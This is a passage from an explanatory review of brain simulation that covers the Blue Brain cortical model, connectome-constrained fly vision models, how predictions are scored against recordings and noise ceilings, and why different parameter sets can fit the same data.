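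Published estimates of how densely neurons are packed ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre, and even the highest was too low to account for the number of synapses. Markram and colleagues made their own count in six rats and got about 109,000. To fill the model's volume, they copied the traced cells, slightly varying the angles and lengths of the branches, and placed the copies in the same proportions as in their sample. They accept that they can't rule out bias in that sample.

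Once the branches were in place, a program predicted the synapses. It first found every point where an axon came close enough to another cell to form one. This gave about 640 million points, far more than the number of synapses in real tissue, so the program deleted contacts, largely at random, until the spacing of synapses along axons and the number of synapses per connection matched measurements. About 37 million synapses remained, in 8 million connections of 1,941 kinds.

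This step assumes that a neuron's shape and position largely determine which neurons it connects to. If real neurons connect more often to some neurons than to others of the same type that are just as close, the model will not reproduce this pattern.

To make the model cells fire, the team distributed 13 classes of ion channel over the branches. A search algorithm adjusted the density of each class until the model cell reproduced features of real recordings, such as the height, width and rate of spikes. The team then copied these densities into other model cells, tested them with stimuli that the algorithm hadn't used, and kept about 40 percent of them.

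**Setting the synapses.** Some synapses get stronger during a burst of spikes and others get weaker. The modellers used five rules to assign each kind of connection one of six patterns of change. Under one rule, connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, always weaken. Under another, connections that the other rules don't cover get the most common pattern.

Synapse strengths were harder to set. With published values, the model's responses were too weak. The team concluded that these values were wrong because an electrode in the cell body measures currents from distant branches poorly. They raised the strengths until the responses matched recordings from nine kinds of connection, which took roughly a threefold increase for excitatory synapses and a twofold increase for inhibitory ones. For most other kinds of connection, they used averages over broad classes,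 such as excitatory to inhibitory.

Other studies had found errors of about the same size, so the explanation is plausible. But the responses would also have been too weak if the model had too few synapses per connection or if its cells leaked too much current, and raising the strengths would have hidden either mistake.

### How the Blue Brain model did in tests

The table lists the main data that went into the model and the main data the team kept for testing. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions followed the measurements exactly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

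| Part of the model | Data used to build it | Data used to test it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix and position of cells | Cell counts from six rats, 2,052 classified neurons | Stains for seven proteins that mark inhibitory cells | Correlation of 0.65 |
| Number of synapses | Traced cells, spacing of synapses, synapses per connection | A count by electron microscopy | 184 million predicted, 182 million counted |
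| Firing of single cells | Responses to steps of current | Responses to other stimuli | About 40 percent of model cells passed, and the team discarded the rest |
| Variability of synapses between trials | Published recordings from pairs of cells | Variability in published recordings | Correlation of 0.8 |
| Strength of synapses | Nine kinds of connection | Ten other kinds | Correlation of 0.6 |
| Activity of the circuit | No recordings of circuit activity | New recordings from slices, published recordings from live rats | Mostly similar |

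The wiring rules produced only 37 million of the 184 million synapses. The rest come from axons that originate outside the model, and the team estimated their number by filling the remaining space on the cells' branches at a density taken from earlier studies. The close match in the number of synapses therefore mostly supports that density and the length of the branches, and is only weak evidence of which cells connect to each other.

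The result for synaptic strength is weaker than the others but more informative, because it concerns kinds of connection the team hadn't used. A correlation of 0.6 means the rule accounts for about 36 percent of the variation among the ten. With so few data points, unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least that far from zero about 7 percent of the time.

The best evidence for the model is a prediction about calcium. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in a fluid with about twice as much calcium as surrounds neurons in a living brain. At that level, the simulated tissue produced slow bursts, about one a second, in which most of the cells fired together. When the team lowered the simulated calcium, which makes synapses release their transmitter less reliably, the firing became irregular and unsynchronised. The team then tested this in real slices and saw the same change.

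Markram and colleagues also compared the model with recordings from live rats, without changing any of its cells or synapses. To imitate the flick of a whisker, they sent one pulse down 60 simulated fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. Most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells generally responded first, as in the rats. However, fewer cells reduced their firing in the model than in the rats. The comparison was only approximate, because the recordings came from the whisker area of anaesthetised adults and the model represents the hind-limb area of a juvenile.

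In another comparison, the model reproduced precisely timed sequences of spikes in groups of three neurons with calcium at 1.25 millimoles per litre, but the sequences disappeared at 1.0. Markram and colleagues give the normal range in a living brain as 0.9 to 1.1, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. In their summary, they write that the simulations reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning". The team did not tune the cells and synapses for the comparisons with live rats, but it had to choose a calcium level, and at least one match depended on that choice.

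Frégnac's criticism that much cruder models also produce lifelike patterns of activity applies to most of these whole-circuit results. Modellers could answer it by running the same tests on a simplified version of the circuit and seeing which ones it fails.

### What the later versions added, and how the project ended

The Blue Brain Project later built larger models. In 2024 it released what its *News and Press Releases* called the largest and most detailed models of two regions of the rat brain, the hippocampus and the somatosensory cortex. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* describes a version of the cortex model that has 211,712 neurons in 2.4 mm³, better models of single cells, and cell densities from a brain atlas.

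Even in this larger piece of tissue, the neurons lack most of their synapses, because the axons that would form them come from parts of the brain outside the model. To compensate, researchers injected fluctuating input into every cell body, using a method from *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026). They set the input separately for each layer and cell type so that the network would fire at low, lifelike rates and respond realistically to brief whisker stimuli.

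This is a reasonable way to study what happens inside the circuit, such as which cells tend to fire together. But the firing rates can no longer count as a test, because the modellers chose the input to produce them. The same goes for the whisker response, which had been one of the tests of the 2015 model.

The Blue Brain Project ran from 2005 to 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* explains that "mission accomplished" meant overcoming most of the major obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a finished model behaves like a mouse's brain. The project's final goals were an open platform for other researchers and a reference model of the whole mouse brain, detailed for most parts and simplified for the less-known ones. The project describes its models as averages, not copies of any one brain, but averaging the parameters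 of several working circuits can produce a circuit that doesn't work.

A small sample probably won't include many exceptions to a rule. Markram and colleagues call their model a first draft and expect experiments to turn up exceptions to its wiring rules.

### Training the unknown numbers on a task

If modellers know what a circuit does, they can adjust its unknown numbers until the model does the same thing. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried this on the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns that correspond to points in the fly's field of view. Many of the real cells don't fire spikes, so the equation for each neuron describes a smoothly changing voltage:

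T × dV/dt = −V + V_rest + e + the sum over all inputs of a × s × N × f(V_in)

V is the neuron's voltage, T its time constant and V_rest its resting voltage. The term e is the light signal, which only the photoreceptors receive. N is the number of synapses from each input, s is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit, and a is the strength of a single synapse. V_in is the voltage of the sending cell, and f converts it to an amount of transmitter, which is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it.

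The connectome supplied N. The signs, s, came mostly from data on which genes each cell type uses, plus some guesses. Training had to find the time constants T, the resting voltages V_rest and the synaptic strengths a. Cells of the same type share T and V_rest, and all connections from one type to another share one value of a. That leaves 734 unknown numbers, made up of 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synaptic strengths. One cell type counts twice in the time constants and voltages because it has two separate parts.

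The model has 734 values to fill in, which is a small number for a network of its size. If any neuron could connect to any other, there would be about 2.2 billion. Assuming that the columns repeat reduces this to about 3 million. Knowing which types of neuron connect, and limiting each connection to nearby columns, reduces it to 55,185, and using the synapse counts reduces it to 734.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model on clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion at every point of the image is available. The model's photoreceptors received the clips, and a second, smaller network turned the activity of the model's neurons into an estimate of the motion. Because this second network received the activity at only one instant, the fly circuit had to detect motion by comparing one moment with the next. A standard deep-learning algorithm then adjusted both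 networks to reduce the error. The team trained 50 models this way and concentrated on the ten that did best at the task.

The modellers used no recordings of neural activity in training, so they could test the models' predictions against 26 published studies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference experimenters had established. The models also correctly identified the fly's motion detectors, the T4 cells (which respond to moving bright edges) and the T5 cells (which respond to moving dark ones), and predicted that the cells providing their input aren't tuned to motion, which is also correct. But the models made some mistakes, such as reversing the response of one input cell, Tm4, to a small flash.

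The score of 32 out of 32 can't be credited to training, because Lappalainen and colleagues also built models with the full wiring and random values for the unknown numbers, and these predicted the preferences for brighter or dimmer light accurately too. The wiring and the signs were enough for this, but training mattered for motion, where the random models did poorly.

### What happened when the wiring constraint was weakened

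The team then trained models with less information about the wiring and let the algorithm find the rest. The models needed the signs of the connections to predict whether a cell prefers brighter or dimmer light. They needed the connections between individual cells to predict which cells respond to the direction of motion, and also the synapse counts to get the preferred direction right. When the team specified only which cell types connect, and the models had to learn the rest, including the signs, they predicted poorly despite being trained on the same task.

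A network can learn to detect motion without working the way the fly does. To estimate the best possible performance on the task, Lappalainen and colleagues trained ordinary image-processing networks with no fly wiring. The units in those networks don't correspond to particular fly neurons, so the networks can't predict what any one neuron does.

Another experiment tested whether modellers can ignore differences between cell types, as they do when they give every cell the same value. When the team merged the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and did the same for T5, the predictions were just as good. But when they merged all 37 excitatory types into one, all 22 inhibitory types into another and the few mixed types into a third, the predictions were about as poor as with random values. In this circuit, at least, the differences between types matter, though the finer differences between some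 subtypes don't.

Even with the full wiring, the 50 models disagreed about T4c, a cell subtype that responds to upward motion in the fly. In one group of models it preferred upward motion, in another it preferred downward motion, and in the third it had no preference. The group that correctly predicted upward motion had the lowest average error on the task, 5.297, but the error of the group that predicted downward motion was less than half a percent higher, at 5.316. The group with no preference had an average error of 5.357.

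To investigate when training is likely to find the right answer, Lappalainen and colleagues used artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network as a brain whose wiring they knew but whose synaptic strengths they didn't, trained a copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching units. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 percent did. When they also supplied rough estimates of the strengths, the median stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. The method should therefore work best in sparsely connected circuits, or where synapse counts are a good guide to strength.

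Training a model on a task also requires knowing what the circuit is for, which supports the critics who say that understanding has to come first. Researchers had studied motion detection in flies for decades before anyone trained this model. For most of the brain, nobody could write down the task. The fly's visual system also does much more than detect motion, and training on a single task does not ensure that the model gets the rest right. The model leaves out gap junctions and neuromodulators, and training could partly hide these omissions by distorting the parameters that the model does include.

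### Why data that fill gaps cannot also test the model

All four methods can use up data that modellers would otherwise keep for testing, and a model tends to look better on data used to build it. In the Blue Brain model, for example, the correlation for synaptic strengths was 0.9 for the connections that the team had used to correct the strengths, and 0.6 for those they hadn't.

It is often harder to tell whether a test is independent. The test of how much synapses vary between trials used figures from three papers that the Blue Brain team had also used for its synapse rules. Those figures may not have been used to build the model, but any quirk in how the experimenters prepared or selected their cells would affect both the model and the test.

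Using data to choose between finished models has the same effect as using the data to set a parameter. Lappalainen and colleagues point out that if you keep only the models in which T4c prefers upward motion, those models also simulate two of its input cells, Mi4 and Mi9, correctly. This is a good way to learn about other cells from one measurement. But the modeller has then put in T4c's preference, so only the results for the other cells can still count as predictions.

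Modellers who give every cell the same value, or who borrow a value, also face the problem if they choose the value by seeing which one produces the behaviour they want. Sarma and colleagues planned to use OpenWorm's validation tests to constrain the simulation, and any test used that way becomes part of building the model.

In describing its method, the Blue Brain Project forbids tuning a model to pass a particular validation test, but it also tells modellers to repeat Markram's cycle of testing and correction until the model is consistent with everything known about the brain. Each correction might be justified, and the model might improve, but by the end the team would have used every existing recording to decide when to stop. Only a new experiment, like the one with calcium in brain slices, could then test the model.

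## Testing a simulation against recorded brain activity

The most common test of a brain model is to fit it to part of a recording and check how well it predicts the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues list this as one of two ways to evaluate a finished model. The other is to give the model a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

How much a good prediction proves depends on which data the modeller held back from fitting. If the modeller held back the second half of a recording, the model only has to predict slightly later activity in the same animal. Predicting a different animal's activity, or the response to a kind of stimulus not used in fitting, is harder. The modeller also has to compare the model's score with the score of a very crude method and with the best score any model could get.

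### Three ways to score a match

Let y be a neuron's recorded activity at each moment and p the model's prediction. Modellers mostly use one of three scores:

- Mean absolute error = the average of |p − y|
- Correlation = Cov(p, y) / √(Var(p) × Var(y))
- Explained variance = 1 − (the average of (y − p)²) / Var(y)

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and Cov is the covariance, which is large when two signals rise and fall together.

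Correlation and explained variance can give very different scores. Suppose a model predicts every rise and fall in a neuron's activity at the right time but makes each one three times as large as it should be. Its correlation is 1, because correlation ignores size. But its error at each moment is twice the activity's real deviation from its average, so the average squared error is four times the variance. The explained variance is therefore 1 − 4, or −3, which is worse than the 0 a flat line at the neuron's average would score.

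Mean absolute error has a different weakness. It can give a better score to a model that misses a burst of activity entirely than to one that predicts the burst slightly too early, even though the second model is more like the neuron. If a neuron is silent in nine frames of a film and has an activity of 1 in the tenth, a model that always predicts silence is wrong by 1 in one frame, so its average error is 0.1. A model that predicts a burst of the right size one frame too early is wrong by 1 in two frames, so its average error is 0.2.

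### The noise ceiling

An animal's neurons don't respond in exactly the same way each time it sees the same film. We can write a neuron's response as y = s + n, where s is the part that repeats and n is the part that varies from trial to trial, and we assume the two are unrelated. A perfect model of how the neuron responds to the film would predict s exactly, but it couldn't predict n.

Because n is unrelated to s, the covariance of s and y is just Var(s), while the variance of y is Var(s) + Var(n). Putting these into the formula for correlation gives the best score that a model could reach, which is called the noise ceiling:

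ceiling = Var(s) / √(Var(s) × (Var(s) + Var(n))) = √(Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(n)))

If the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 3, a perfect model's predictions have a correlation of √(1/4), or 0.5, with the response recorded on a single trial. A model that scores 0.4 has therefore reached 80 percent of the highest possible correlation, although 0.4 looks poor by itself.

Explained variance has a ceiling too. In the same example, a perfect model explains 1 − 3/4, or 25 percent, of the variance. A model with a correlation of 0.4 explains at most 0.4², or 16 percent, which is 64 percent of what can be explained. So one paper might give this model a score of 80 percent, based on correlation, and another might give it 64 percent, based on explained variance.

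Averaging over repeated trials raises the ceiling because the noise partly cancels. With ten trials, the noise variance falls from 3 to 0.3, and the ceiling rises to √(1/1.3), or 0.88. The same model that scored 0.4 on single trials now scores 0.70.

In practice nobody knows the signal variance in advance, so experimenters have to estimate it from repeats. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, use this formula for N trials:

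ceiling = √((N × A − B) / ((N − 1) × A))

A is the variance of the response averaged over trials, and B is the average variance of the single trials. In the example with ten trials, A is 1.3 and B is 4, which gives √(9/11.7), or 0.88 again. Wang and colleagues divide each neuron's correlation by this ceiling, so a perfect model would score 1.

The method needs repeated presentations of the same stimulus, so it can't give a ceiling for spontaneous activity. It also treats any activity that doesn't repeat with the stimulus as noise, including the effects of changes in alertness. A model that also receives, for example, the animal's pupil size might predict some of that activity.

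Experimenters also often leave out neurons that respond unreliably. For *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, researchers recorded 29,608 neurons in the visual cortex of six mice, showed the mice 500 test images ten times each, and kept the 14,504 neurons with reliable responses. Excluding the rest is reasonable because a model can't predict responses that aren't repeatable, but the resulting scores describe only about half of the recorded neurons.

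### Forecasting activity in a zebrafish brain

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is the first public test of forecasting neural activity that covers nearly a whole vertebrate brain at the level of single cells. The researchers recorded the brain activity of a six-day-old zebrafish larva for two hours while patterns moved beneath it or flashed. Its head was fixed, but it could move its tail, and the patterns responded to its attempts to swim. The recording covers 71,721 neurons, with one reading every 0.9 seconds.

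A model receives either the last 4 readings or the last 256 (nearly four minutes) and predicts the next 32 (about half a minute). The score is the mean absolute error. For eight of the nine kinds of stimulus, Lueckmann and colleagues used 70 percent of the data for training, 10 percent for choosing between models and 20 percent for testing. They used the ninth only for testing.

They also set two crude baselines. One predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The other predicts that it will match the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus.

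Most of the trained models had smaller errors than the baselines. But with only 4 readings, just 53 of 120 training runs beat the average response to the stimulus at the end of the half minute.

With 256 readings, four of the five types of model did about equally well. One of the four, Time-Mix, predicts each neuron's activity only from that neuron's past, so a model can do as well as any of the others on this test without representing connections between neurons. Either the activity of other neurons adds little at one reading a second, or the models that could have used it failed to do so. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the models are missing something.

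One model, TiDE, did badly on the ninth kind of stimulus because it relied on information about the stimulus and had never been trained on that kind. A test on familiar stimuli alone would not have revealed this weakness.

Nobody knows the noise ceiling for this recording, so we can't say how close the best model is to perfect. Some of the error comes from randomness in the synapses, and some from things the experimenters didn't measure, such as neuromodulators and smells. Lueckmann and colleagues also accept that mean absolute error is a very limited score, and suggest checking whether predicted activity has realistic statistics, such as the right mix of fast and slow fluctuations.

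These first results compare forecasting methods, since none of the models contained the fish's wiring. But Lueckmann and colleagues are also mapping that wiring, and when they finish, modellers will be able to test a simulation built from it against the same fish's recorded activity.

### Pooling recordings from 284 worms

*Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System* (Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues, 2024) combined eight public datasets covering 284 worms, because no single worm recording is long enough to train a large network. Some worms were crawling, some were held still and some were asleep. Each dataset averaged between 34 and 110 identified neurons per worm, and 247 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons appeared in at least one recording.

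Simeon and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second half. The test therefore measured prediction at later times, but only in worms that were also in the training data. The networks had to predict only the next reading, two thirds of a second ahead.

The baseline used each neuron's current reading as the prediction for its next one, and it was hard to beat. Its average squared error was 0.03541, or about 4 percent of the original variance, since Simeon and colleagues had scaled each neuron's activity to a variance of 1 before smoothing it. A simple linear model did practically the same, with an error of 0.03533. Among the more complex networks, only the recurrent ones, which carry a memory from one step to the next, beat the baseline. Calcium signals change slowly, and smoothing makes neighbouring readings even more alike,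 so a network can predict one step ahead very accurately without having learned much about the worm.

Simeon and colleagues also ran the networks on artificial data in which each step was random. No method can beat copying the last value on such data, and none of the networks did. If one had, it would have meant that there was a bug or that test data had leaked into training.

Predicting further ahead means feeding the network its own predictions, so errors build up. Zanichelli and colleagues credit this work with predictions that hold for about 20 seconds, or 30 steps, but Simeon and colleagues don't give that figure. They ran the trained networks for 180 steps, or two minutes, compared the results only qualitatively, and concluded that they had not achieved long-range prediction. The 20-second figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

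The networks' prediction errors kept falling as the training data grew, at similar rates whichever laboratory the recordings came from. More recordings should therefore improve the predictions, though the networks could predict better without coming to work like a worm's nervous system.

### Predicting a mouse's response to new kinds of stimulus

Wang and colleagues recorded excitatory neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were watching videos, and trained a network to predict the responses. The network's shared core turns the video into 512 features, taking account of the mouse's running speed and pupil size. The model then predicts each neuron's response using a position in the image and a weight for each feature, both specific to that neuron.

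The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses to video from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, then froze it. For four new mice, they fitted only the remaining parts of the model, using each mouse's responses to between 4 and 76 minutes of natural video. They compared the results with models trained from scratch on one mouse.

The team tested the model on new natural videos and on kinds of stimulus that no part of the model had been trained on, including still images, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots.

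On natural videos, the models with the shared core reached a median score above 0.65 of the noise ceiling in all four mice with less than 30 minutes of training data. Models trained from scratch needed more than an hour to reach the same score. On the striped patches, the models with the shared core scored above 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of natural video, while the other models again needed more than an hour.

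These are strong results for this kind of test, but a score of 0.65 means that the model accounts for at most about 42 percent (0.65 squared) of the variance that repeats from trial to trial in the typical neuron's response.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model reproduced properties that neuroscientists normally measure one neuron at a time. Many cells in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. For the 11 percent of neurons most strongly tuned in the model, the angle each neuron preferred in the model differed from the angle it preferred in the mouse by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43 percent of neurons, the difference was 7 degrees. This check matters because a model could score well on average and still get many neurons' preferences wrong.

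The model covers only parts of the visual cortex in mice passively watching a screen. Within those limits, testing it on new stimuli is much more convincing than testing whether it can predict the next reading, because new stimuli disrupt many of the regularities a network could otherwise exploit.

### Fitting a human-sized network to brain scans

Nobody can record most of the neurons in a human brain, so researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai fitted their model to scans. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version. Both models are based on scans of one person, Jianfeng Feng, who led the work.

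The model divides the brain into 23,863 cubes, or voxels, that are 3 mm across. One type of scan gave the amount of grey matter in each voxel, which set its number of neurons. Another showed the paths of nerve fibres, which set the chance of a connection between two voxels. Within a voxel the wiring follows general patterns, partly taken from the visual cortex of cats, and is otherwise random.

The team then fitted the model to functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. A formula converts the firing rate in each voxel into a predicted blood signal. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real scan every 0.8 seconds and adjusts the strengths of the synapses to reduce the difference. The team couldn't fit trillions of synapses separately, so neurons of the same type in the same part of a voxel share one distribution of synapse strengths.

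With Feng at rest, the average correlation between model and scan was 0.93. But the algorithm had used the same scan to set the synapses, so the model was not predicting anything new. The team also chose whichever time lag between the two signals gave the highest correlation.

The match during a task is a better test. Feng looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. In the 2024 version, the team used the scan of the primary visual cortex to estimate the input to inject there. The simulation then had to produce the activity everywhere else with the synapses it had been given at rest. The average correlation was about 0.52, with 0.79 in the cerebellum and 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual cortex tended to match better.

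So the wiring probably carries some useful information about how activity spreads. But signals in different parts of the brain often rise and fall together during a task, so a simple formula that predicts each region's activity from that of the visual cortex might also do fairly well. Without comparing the simulation to such a formula, it's hard to know how much simulating billions of neurons improves the predictions.

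The project is also known for a correlation "over 0.65", from the 2023 version. In their summary, Lu and colleagues describe this as a correlation between the model and its biological counterpart. In the detailed results, 0.655 is the correlation between Feng's ratings of the pictures and the ratings predicted from the model's activity. The match to the scans was 0.75 across the cortex, after the team fed the model fitted signals for three regions.

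The team trained a linear formula to predict the ratings from Feng's real brain activity, then applied it to the simulated activity. There were only 18 pictures, and the team dropped two because the fit was poor. The correlation was 0.655, which with 16 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.87. In the 2024 version, which had 30 trials and one input region, the correlation was 0.575.

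### What a scan can show about single cells

An average cortical voxel in the Fudan model contains about 834,000 neurons. If they fire 7 times a second, each scanner reading reflects about 4.7 million spikes, and the model's blood signal depends only on the number of spikes. The predicted scan would be the same if half the neurons doubled their firing rate and the other half fell silent, or if every neuron swapped its activity with another neuron in the voxel.

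Averages are also much easier to predict than individual cells. If 834,000 neurons vary independently, the random variation in their average is about 900 times smaller than in a single neuron. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore much harder to achieve with one neuron than with a voxel's average.

The Fudan team's own procedure shows how little can be learned about cells from the scans. The team fitted the synapses in a much smaller network, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and used the results to set up the full one. Lu and colleagues report that larger networks give highly consistent scans, which makes the fitting feasible. But if a network with 430 times fewer neurons produces nearly the same signal, then matching the signal is no evidence that the full network has the right number of neurons, let alone the right connections between them.

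Lifelike firing rates are not independent evidence either. In the preprint version, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) say they chose the synapses' starting strengths so that neurons would fire steadily at 10 to 20 spikes a second.

Comparing a simulation with scans can still test claims about large regions, such as whether a fibre path between two areas matters. Lu and colleagues write that their model's fit to voxel signals is of limited use for establishing its scientific value.

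### What the largest simulations have been compared with

The team also tested the Fudan model's software. They put a small network inside the large one and ran the same small network separately on an ordinary processor. Over one second, the spikes occurred in the same millisecond in both, and the voltages differed by less than one part in 10,000. When the team shortened the time step from a millisecond to a thousandth of a millisecond, the voltages changed by about 5 percent. These verification checks show only that the program is reasonably accurate over a short time.

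Many very large simulations have mainly been tests of computing performance. Lu and colleagues list a 2012 run with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses that took 388 seconds to simulate one second. Their own simulation took 65 seconds per simulated second, using 14,012 graphics processors, with neurons averaging 7 spikes per second. These times can be used to compare one machine and program with others.

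More recently, researchers ran a model of the mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, and others ran a human-scale network on JUPITER in Germany. The terms "mouse cortex" and "human-scale" refer to the size of the network relative to a brain. The Fugaku model has about 2,600 synapses per neuron, while the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex has over 4,000. This is a fair comparison of anatomy, but measuring a model's size or speed doesn't test its activity against recordings.

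These runs do remove an obstacle, since anyone who eventually has good data for a whole mouse cortex will need a computer and software that can handle it. Zanichelli and colleagues think memory and the speed of communication between processors now limit mammalian simulations more than raw computing power does, but they regard the shortage of data as the more fundamental problem.

The Fudan network has about as many neurons as a human brain but fewer connections. Its cortical neurons receive 1,000 inputs each on average and its cerebellar neurons receive 100, whereas a human neuron can have as many as 10,000. The model also leaves out learning and the delays between neurons. A fly model built on a real connectome has far fewer neurons but makes many more specific predictions that can be checked.

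### Why a network can predict activity without the brain's mechanism

Suppose neuron C drives neurons A and B, and its signal reaches A slightly earlier. An experimenter records A and B but not C. A network trained on the recording will learn that B tends to fire just after A, and it will predict B well, even on held-out data, because C is still driving both neurons. But A has no effect on B, so silencing A in the animal would not change B's firing.

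Testing a model on held-out data can show whether it has merely memorised its training data, but it can't reveal this kind of mistake, because the same misleading pattern appears in both halves of the recording. More data doesn't help either if C is missing from all of it. Even when every neuron is recorded, the activity may not be enough to determine the connections.

The Wang model has no connections between its neurons, so switching off one would not affect its neighbours. Every predicted response comes from the shared core, whose parts don't correspond to cells in the mouse. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, the model is a simulation of part of the visual cortex, not an attempted emulation.

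Conversely, a model with the right mechanism can score badly if it starts in a slightly wrong state and its activity drifts away from the animal's, or if its bursts come a little early, as in the example of the ten frames. A low score on a long forecast is therefore weaker evidence against a mechanistic model than it looks. Comparing average responses to a repeated stimulus is fairer, because the model and the animal begin each trial with the same input.

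Models that predict brain activity without representing the mechanism behind it are still very useful. An experimenter has perhaps an hour or two with a mouse before it gets tired or the recording becomes unstable, but can show a model of its visual cortex any number of images, then test the most interesting predictions in a live animal. Researchers can keep using the model even after the mouse's brain has been cut up for mapping. Wang and colleagues built such a model for the mouse whose cubic millimetre of cortex was mapped, and its scores on new videos ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 of the noise ceiling.

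The same model also contained information about anatomy. From the 512 weights that describe each neuron's response, Wang and colleagues could predict which of four visual areas the neuron was in with 68 percent accuracy (25 percent by chance) and which of 11 types it belonged to with 32 percent accuracy (9 percent by chance). They report that related studies found the weights also help predict which neurons connect, beyond what the closeness of their branches would predict. Modellers who have wiring but few recordings need such links between structure and function, although 32 percent is too low to identify the types of individual cells reliably.

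Predictors can also help to judge mechanistic models. If a network built without wiring data predicts half of a neuron's repeatable variance, and a connectome-based model with the same inputs predicts only a quarter, the connectome-based model is missing something in the recording. Nobody knows the noise ceiling in ZAPBench, but the best forecast so far shows that at least that much of the fish's activity is predictable. A simulation built from the fish's own wiring will have to be compared with that forecast.

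## Why different models can fit the same data

A model can have exactly the right equations and still match a recording with the wrong numbers in them. Take a cell whose voltage V equals its input I divided by its conductance g, which measures how easily current leaks out through the membrane:

V = I / g

A cell with an input of 2 and a conductance of 1 has a voltage of 2. So does a cell with an input of 4 and a conductance of 2, or any other cell whose input is twice its conductance. An experimenter who records only the voltage can't tell these cells apart, however long the recording lasts.

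Injecting current distinguishes the two cells. With 2 more units of input, the first cell's voltage rises to 4/1 = 4 and the second's to 6/2 = 3. The voltage rises by 2/g, where g is the conductance, so measuring the rise gives the conductance. Multiplying the conductance by the original voltage then gives the original input.

Biologists call it degeneracy when different sets of parameters produce the same activity or behaviour. In a perturbation experiment, researchers change a circuit and record what follows. Injecting current is one such change, and it can help tell real circuits apart too. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, it can shift the timing of a network of rhythmic neurons in a way that reveals how strongly they connect. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recordings without perturbations are often not enough to determine a brain model's parameters.

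### Twenty million versions of a stomach circuit

The best-studied example of degeneracy comes from a small group of neurons that moves the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In the pyloric rhythm, three kinds of cell fire bursts of spikes in a repeating order. A pacemaker fires first, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a three-cell model of this circuit. They gave each of its seven synapses one of five or six strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance). They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. The versions had different mixtures of ion channels, but each behaved like a real cell of its type when isolated. They simulated every combination of the 135,000 sets of synapse strengths and 150 sets of cells, a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

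About 20 percent of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues compared those circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They counted a circuit as realistic only if every measure fell within two standard deviations of its average in the lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total.

The realistic circuits had little in common. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the realistic circuits. This synapse is also weak in the real animal, so the simulations correctly showed that its strength matters. Even among circuits whose rhythms agreed to within 10 percent on all 15 measures, most synapses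 varied over the whole range.

This shows which circuits would work, but animals may not use all of them. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. Measurements support a more modest version of the claim. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports that any given parameter varies two- to sixfold between animals, whereas synapses in the model could vary by several orders of magnitude. Either animals control their synapses more tightly than the rhythm requires, or a model with three simplified cells tolerates more variation than the real circuit. Even a twofold range is wide for a modeller, because a smaller change silenced the integrate-and-fire neuron in the first worked example.

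### Why an average of working models can fail

Since 97.8 percent of the combinations in the stomach model failed, a modeller can't choose a value from each parameter's range without considering the other parameters. The usual method, which is to measure each parameter in several animals and take the average, doesn't account for this.

In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed that averaging data from neurons that behave alike can produce a model that behaves differently. They made 2,000 model neurons with random values for five ion-channel conductances and found 164 that fired exactly one spike in each burst. They treated these as if they were recordings of the same neuron in 164 animals. A model neuron built from their average conductances fired three spikes in each burst.

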